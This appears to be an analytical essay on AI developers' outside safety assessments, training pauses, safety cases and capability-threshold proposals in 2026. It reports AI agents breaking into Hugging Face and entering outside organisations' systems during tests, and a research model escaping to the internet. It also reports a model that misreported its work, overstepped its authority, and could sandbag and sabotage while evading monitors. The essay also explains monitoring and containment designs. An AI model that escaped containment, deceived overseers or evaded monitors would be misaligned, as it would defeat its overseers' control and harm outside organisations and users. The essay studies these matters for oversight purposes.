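| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Goodfire works more like a contractor than an auditor, since its main readers are the people whose models it studies.

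OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer assess. Apollo can publish what employees tell it, such as an engineer's statement that a team skipped a safety test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn that a team had skipped a test.

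### Whether the agreements meet Altman's promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's outside assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team from Apollo, one of the assessors, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

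These limits could keep assessors from learning what employees know, as apparently happened to the FAA with MCAS. An assessor who can browse internal messages may come across a problem by chance, and an employee may be more willing to mention one in a private conversation with the assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI's protocols also provide for dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

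Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed disagreed. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they thought the new terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. All three may resent the company, but they know how it works with outsiders in practice.

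On the published terms, the critics are right about the promise, because employees do not normally need permission to talk to most of their colleagues and do not leave after six weeks. The agreements are still valuable because they give access to training records and unreleased models, which is much more than Apollo had in its three days with Astra. Nathan Calvin, another critic quoted by thezvi, called the collaborations reasonable and thought they could be a good first step towards broader ones.

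None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is a more important gap for the timing of releases. An assessor could find that a test works well without learning that managers ignored the result. Transluce may come closest to filling this gap. It and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, that would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

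### Anthropic's progress on its own pledge

Anthropic has moved faster and appears to have offered more. By mid-October it had announced that six METR staff would get "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. This arrangement is separate from METR's study of research speed, which began before Amodei made his pledge.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Mother Jones considers it far short of the independence standard for those examiners. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thought it was too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that large banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. He still preferred the arrangement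 to having none, and wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

A small team can do useful work if it chooses its questions well. Six evaluators could not vouch for every model, but they could follow one release decision from the first tests to the final approval and compare it with Anthropic's written policy. The public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their findings, and the heavy redactions in November show how much that depends on the terms of the review.

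### What companies are obliged to allow

Both pledges were voluntary. OpenAI also linked its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported in September 2026 was voluntary too. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described the accord as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. This requirement is looser than employee-like access, so the November agreements could satisfy the accord and still break Altman's promise. The accord provides for controls, audits and a committee of each company's board.

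State legislatures and Congress are working on auditing requirements too. Mother Jones reports that, for now, groups like METR get access only if a company chooses to grant it. An assessor that finds the terms too narrow can refuse to take part, as Tractebel refused to certify the dam at Brumadinho, but the company can then invite someone else.

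## How safety evidence has affected AI releases and pauses

Outside assessors still see only part of how an AI company decides on a release, so most of what the public knows comes from the companies. The main source for OpenAI's August 2026 pause is its own *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic described its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Journalists reported most of the later decisions from company statements. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) covered GPT-6.1 Astra, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) covered OpenAI's October restart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI) reported on the delay that Anthropic announced in November.

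Two rows of the table use a different kind of source from the rest. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a Financial Times report in which a tester criticised OpenAI. The last row's claim that Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models (its most capable ones) is unconfirmed, because Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a republished commentary, is weak support for it.

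| When | What the company planned | Evidence or incident | What it did | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI: safety tests of new models | None | Gave testers days, compared with six months for GPT-4 | None | City AM |
| By 18 August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Paused this training and tightened security | Two weeks | OpenAI |
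| August 2026 | OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | The same break-in, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Held the run until 28 August | At least ten days | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Claude had entered outside organisations' systems during tests | Paused them | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| 7 August to 3 September 2026 | OpenAI: development and release of GPT-6 Astra | A possible, then confirmed, Critical rating for hacking | Paused some work, added safeguards and released in stages | Several weeks | OpenAI |
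| September 2026 | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Paused training until 1 October | Four to ten days | Beaumont; The Straits Times |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Held the model back | Open-ended | Beaumont |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: training of its next model | No incident | Moved the start to January | At least six weeks | WPXI |
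| November 2026 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | Reportedly put releases on hold | Open-ended | Freedom Bunker |

### Pauses after incidents

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. Fortune reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

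OpenAI had misjudged where the danger was. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it used on its products to that test. It later reported that, according to retrospective tests, the product safeguards in place at the time would have prevented the attack.

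The new monitoring covers far more of this work. Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause probably delayed some safety research too, though OpenAI tried to limit the delay by moving that research into the new, more secure environments first.

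In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in the week before 28 September and promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this three weeks later. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It also cut training off from the internet.

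The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found earlier in 2026 in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

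In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In August, it halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

### A model that failed its tests

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of test results stopping a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

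These faults would also have made the model a worse product. Someone who pays an agent to do a job wants an accurate report of whether the job is done. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

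By waiting, OpenAI gave up some of the benefit of a model that was less lazy than earlier ones, meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding this laziness and staying within authority. OpenAI may still benefit from much of its investment in GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hopes to train the same base model further and build later GPT-6 models from it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still described GPT-6.1 Astra as held back.

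### Both sides of the GPT-6 Astra decision

OpenAI first delayed GPT-6 Astra and then released it on the basis of safety evidence. This is the pattern Wei Dai's argument requires, because OpenAI waited for a particular solution. If the safeguards had taken until November, OpenAI's own rules would have required it to wait, so faster safety work very probably meant an earlier release. The public was worse off only if the safeguards were weaker than OpenAI believed, or if the remaining risk was acceptable to the company but not to everyone else.

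OpenAI's tests provide some evidence that Astra's safeguards worked. In tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for hacking assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59 per cent (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). OpenAI therefore also relied on filters, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts and limited access to the strongest hacking abilities. It expected these precautions to block some legitimate work at first.

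OpenAI also released Astra despite having measured a decline in the model's monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

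OpenAI answered that these failures appeared mainly when testers asked for them, and that Astra was less likely to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model may also receive fewer flags because it is better at evading monitors. Whether this weakens the result depends on how much the flags relied on the model's written reasoning.

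### Shorter tests and more flexible rules

Some decisions have also made faster releases easier. In April 2025, City AM reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models. A current tester called this reckless. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

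Automated tests can save time without omitting anything, as extra reviewers can at the FDA, so a shorter testing period doesn't by itself show that testing got worse. The complaint that OpenAI no longer rigorously tested for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, was more serious because automation can't make up for tests that aren't run.

Days later OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to

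1. confirm that the risks had really changed;
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
3. judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

The clause has a reasonable purpose, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a strict safeguard on OpenAI's model may inconvenience honest customers and stop few attackers. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and other companies could adopt the same rule. If most developers blocked 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a newcomer blocked 50 per cent, a developer that lowered its figure to 60 per cent would still be more protective than the newcomer, and its rivals could cite both companies when they lowered theirs. The third condition is meant to prevent this, but it depends on forecasting the total risk, which nobody can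 do precisely. OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September 2026 did not invoke the clause.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a similar commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version no longer requires a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have a large enough lead for the pledge to apply.

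### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining, the first stage of training, would begin in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it operates.

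It moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious and how many remain.

Anthropic's delay before pretraining partly addresses the objection from Feakins and colleagues that AI safety arguments usually begin with a finished model. But Anthropic will end the delay when it is satisfied with its progress, so outsiders have no clear standard to check.

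### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The same day, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that such a case would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour.

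The Indian Express describes three technical parts:

- **Alignment.** Developers check training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit flaws in a test. They track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work must stop. Automated graders may not see a model's written reasoning, since a model that is graded on it might learn to hide its intentions.
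- **Containment.** Partly trained versions of the model attack the closed environment in which training takes place, so that engineers can find and repair its gaps.
- **Monitoring.** A live system alerts someone on call and can pause a run automatically. It stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can later alter.

The proposal also calls for written dissents, before a run, describing how it might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the run. After an incident, the company investigates the root cause.

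Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thought that implementing everything on the list would be far better than current practice, but doubted that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. His doubt is reasonable, since a list of precautions alone is not a safety case. He also wanted an attempted breach to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. AI companies could learn from failed escapes as aviation regulators did from engine failures.

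All three people who approve a run work for OpenAI, whereas a British nuclear company has to satisfy an outside regulator before passing a hold point. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could meet them and still need a separate argument for release.

Seven weeks after calling safety cases an aspiration, OpenAI announced that it had introduced them. It said that safety cases and its stronger requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour "slow the pace of model releases". A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

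The claim is plausible, since GPT-6.1 Astra missed its release and the new security rules delayed research. But OpenAI did not say how many days the requirements had added or which releases they had affected. It also said the requirements gave it greater confidence to move forward safely. Lehane (2026) had made a similar point for OpenAI in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that safety "is what allows progress to go further and benefit more people". OpenAI thus expects safety work to delay some releases and make later ones possible.

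### Proposals to tie capability to safeguards

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Amodei each proposed that developers should not build more capable models until their safeguards had improved. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. The 2026 proposals would let capability grow further if developers could show that they were ready for it.

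Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Society should limit how far AI surpasses people, and relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers should also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that really comes next at position *i* in a text of *N* words, then

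perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5, so lower figures are better. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

According to Infocom, citing TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a threshold. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

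OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which declined in Astra. The choice therefore addresses a weakness the company has seen in its own models. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes the company's acknowledgement that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

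Amodei wants Congress to require companies to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the model, and officials could block it if it reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

He also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* gives the proposed period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day period. According to Freedom Bunker, safety work is exempt and an agency could extend the legal period.

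Under a threshold rule, a developer may proceed once it demonstrates a safeguard, so faster safety work brings the next model forward by design. This is desirable if the demonstration is credible and covers the important dangers, but a threshold doesn't protect against a problem that nobody thought to test for. A fixed waiting period gives people time to discover such problems even if the safeguards look good. However, 90 days may be too short to understand them, and the wait is wasted if there are none to find.

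Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan depends on the regulator behaving well, and that large companies would help write rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The first objection applies to any licence. The second depends on whether the rules cover smaller companies, and Lehane had proposed applying OpenAI's preferred requirements only to the few companies that build the most capable systems.

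### Whether the record shows false confidence

Showing that false confidence led a company to deploy sooner would require evidence that the company relied on safety work when it decided to proceed, that it was wrong about the risk, and that it would otherwise have waited.

On 18 August, OpenAI described network controls designed so that compromising one part of the system would not by itself let anything reach the internet. It was still putting some of the new requirements in place. On 28 August, it restarted its largest training run because it had met them. Within about a month, a configuration error let a research model reach the internet. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that an agent used a public chatbot during a training task and that this leaked users' images.

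OpenAI relied on the safety work, which evidently brought the restart forward, and its containment was weaker than it had hoped. But the escape may have happened in a different run. It could also have happened without the improved controls, and might then have been worse. The episode supports the claim that a company can resume dangerous work too soon after fixing a known fault, but it concerns internal training, not a public release.

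The evidence about Astra's release is weaker. METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, but it is unclear whether these gaps affected the released product. OpenAI also knew that monitorability had declined and disclosed it. So if the launch was a mistake, the dangerous valley may explain it better than false confidence does.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after tests revealed faults, which is evidence against the claim that safety work always speeds up deployment. The shorter tests of 2025 also fit that claim poorly. If competition persuaded OpenAI to test less, releases came sooner because the company did less safety work.

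### Why the record cannot settle the cause

The table's nine rows come from only two companies, and eight of them fall within four months. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to both of OpenAI's August training pauses, and lessons from it changed the safeguards on Astra, so these three cases are not independent tests of how a company responds to danger.

Companies also choose which decisions to announce. A developer gains credit by saying that it delayed a model for safety, but hardly any company would announce that a weak safety argument led it to launch early. The public record therefore probably overrepresents delays relative to hasty releases. Outsiders can count how long OpenAI kept a run on hold after announcing the pause, but they generally cannot check when the company had originally planned to finish.

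Commercial pressures changed at the same time. OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while GPT-6.1 Astra remained on hold. Competition makes waiting harder, although a company with a strong product can wait longer. Mowshowitz argued in September that Anthropic's lead at the top end of the market allowed it to hold back new models.

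Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. Its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay. Other news may have caused the rise, but a company could reasonably expect some investors and customers to value caution, particularly after a year of incidents. Anthropic may have had sincere safety reasons for the delay and still lost less money from it than its length would suggest.

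Finally, nobody can observe what these companies would have done without the safety work. OpenAI might have released Astra in August if it had never tested for Critical hacking ability, or it might have kept the model internal until 2027 if no safeguard had worked. Compared with the first case, the safety programme delayed the release by several weeks, but compared with the second, it brought the release forward by several months.

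Better records could reduce the uncertainty about how safety tests affect releases. Before testing begins, a company could give an outside assessor its planned release date, its estimate of the risk and the results that would make it delay. It would record any changes to these as evidence arrived, and the assessor would publish the full record after the launch. After a dozen releases, these records would show how often test results delayed a release or brought it forward. Comparing the early risk estimates with later incidents would also show whether companies were overconfident, at least about failures common enough to have occurred.
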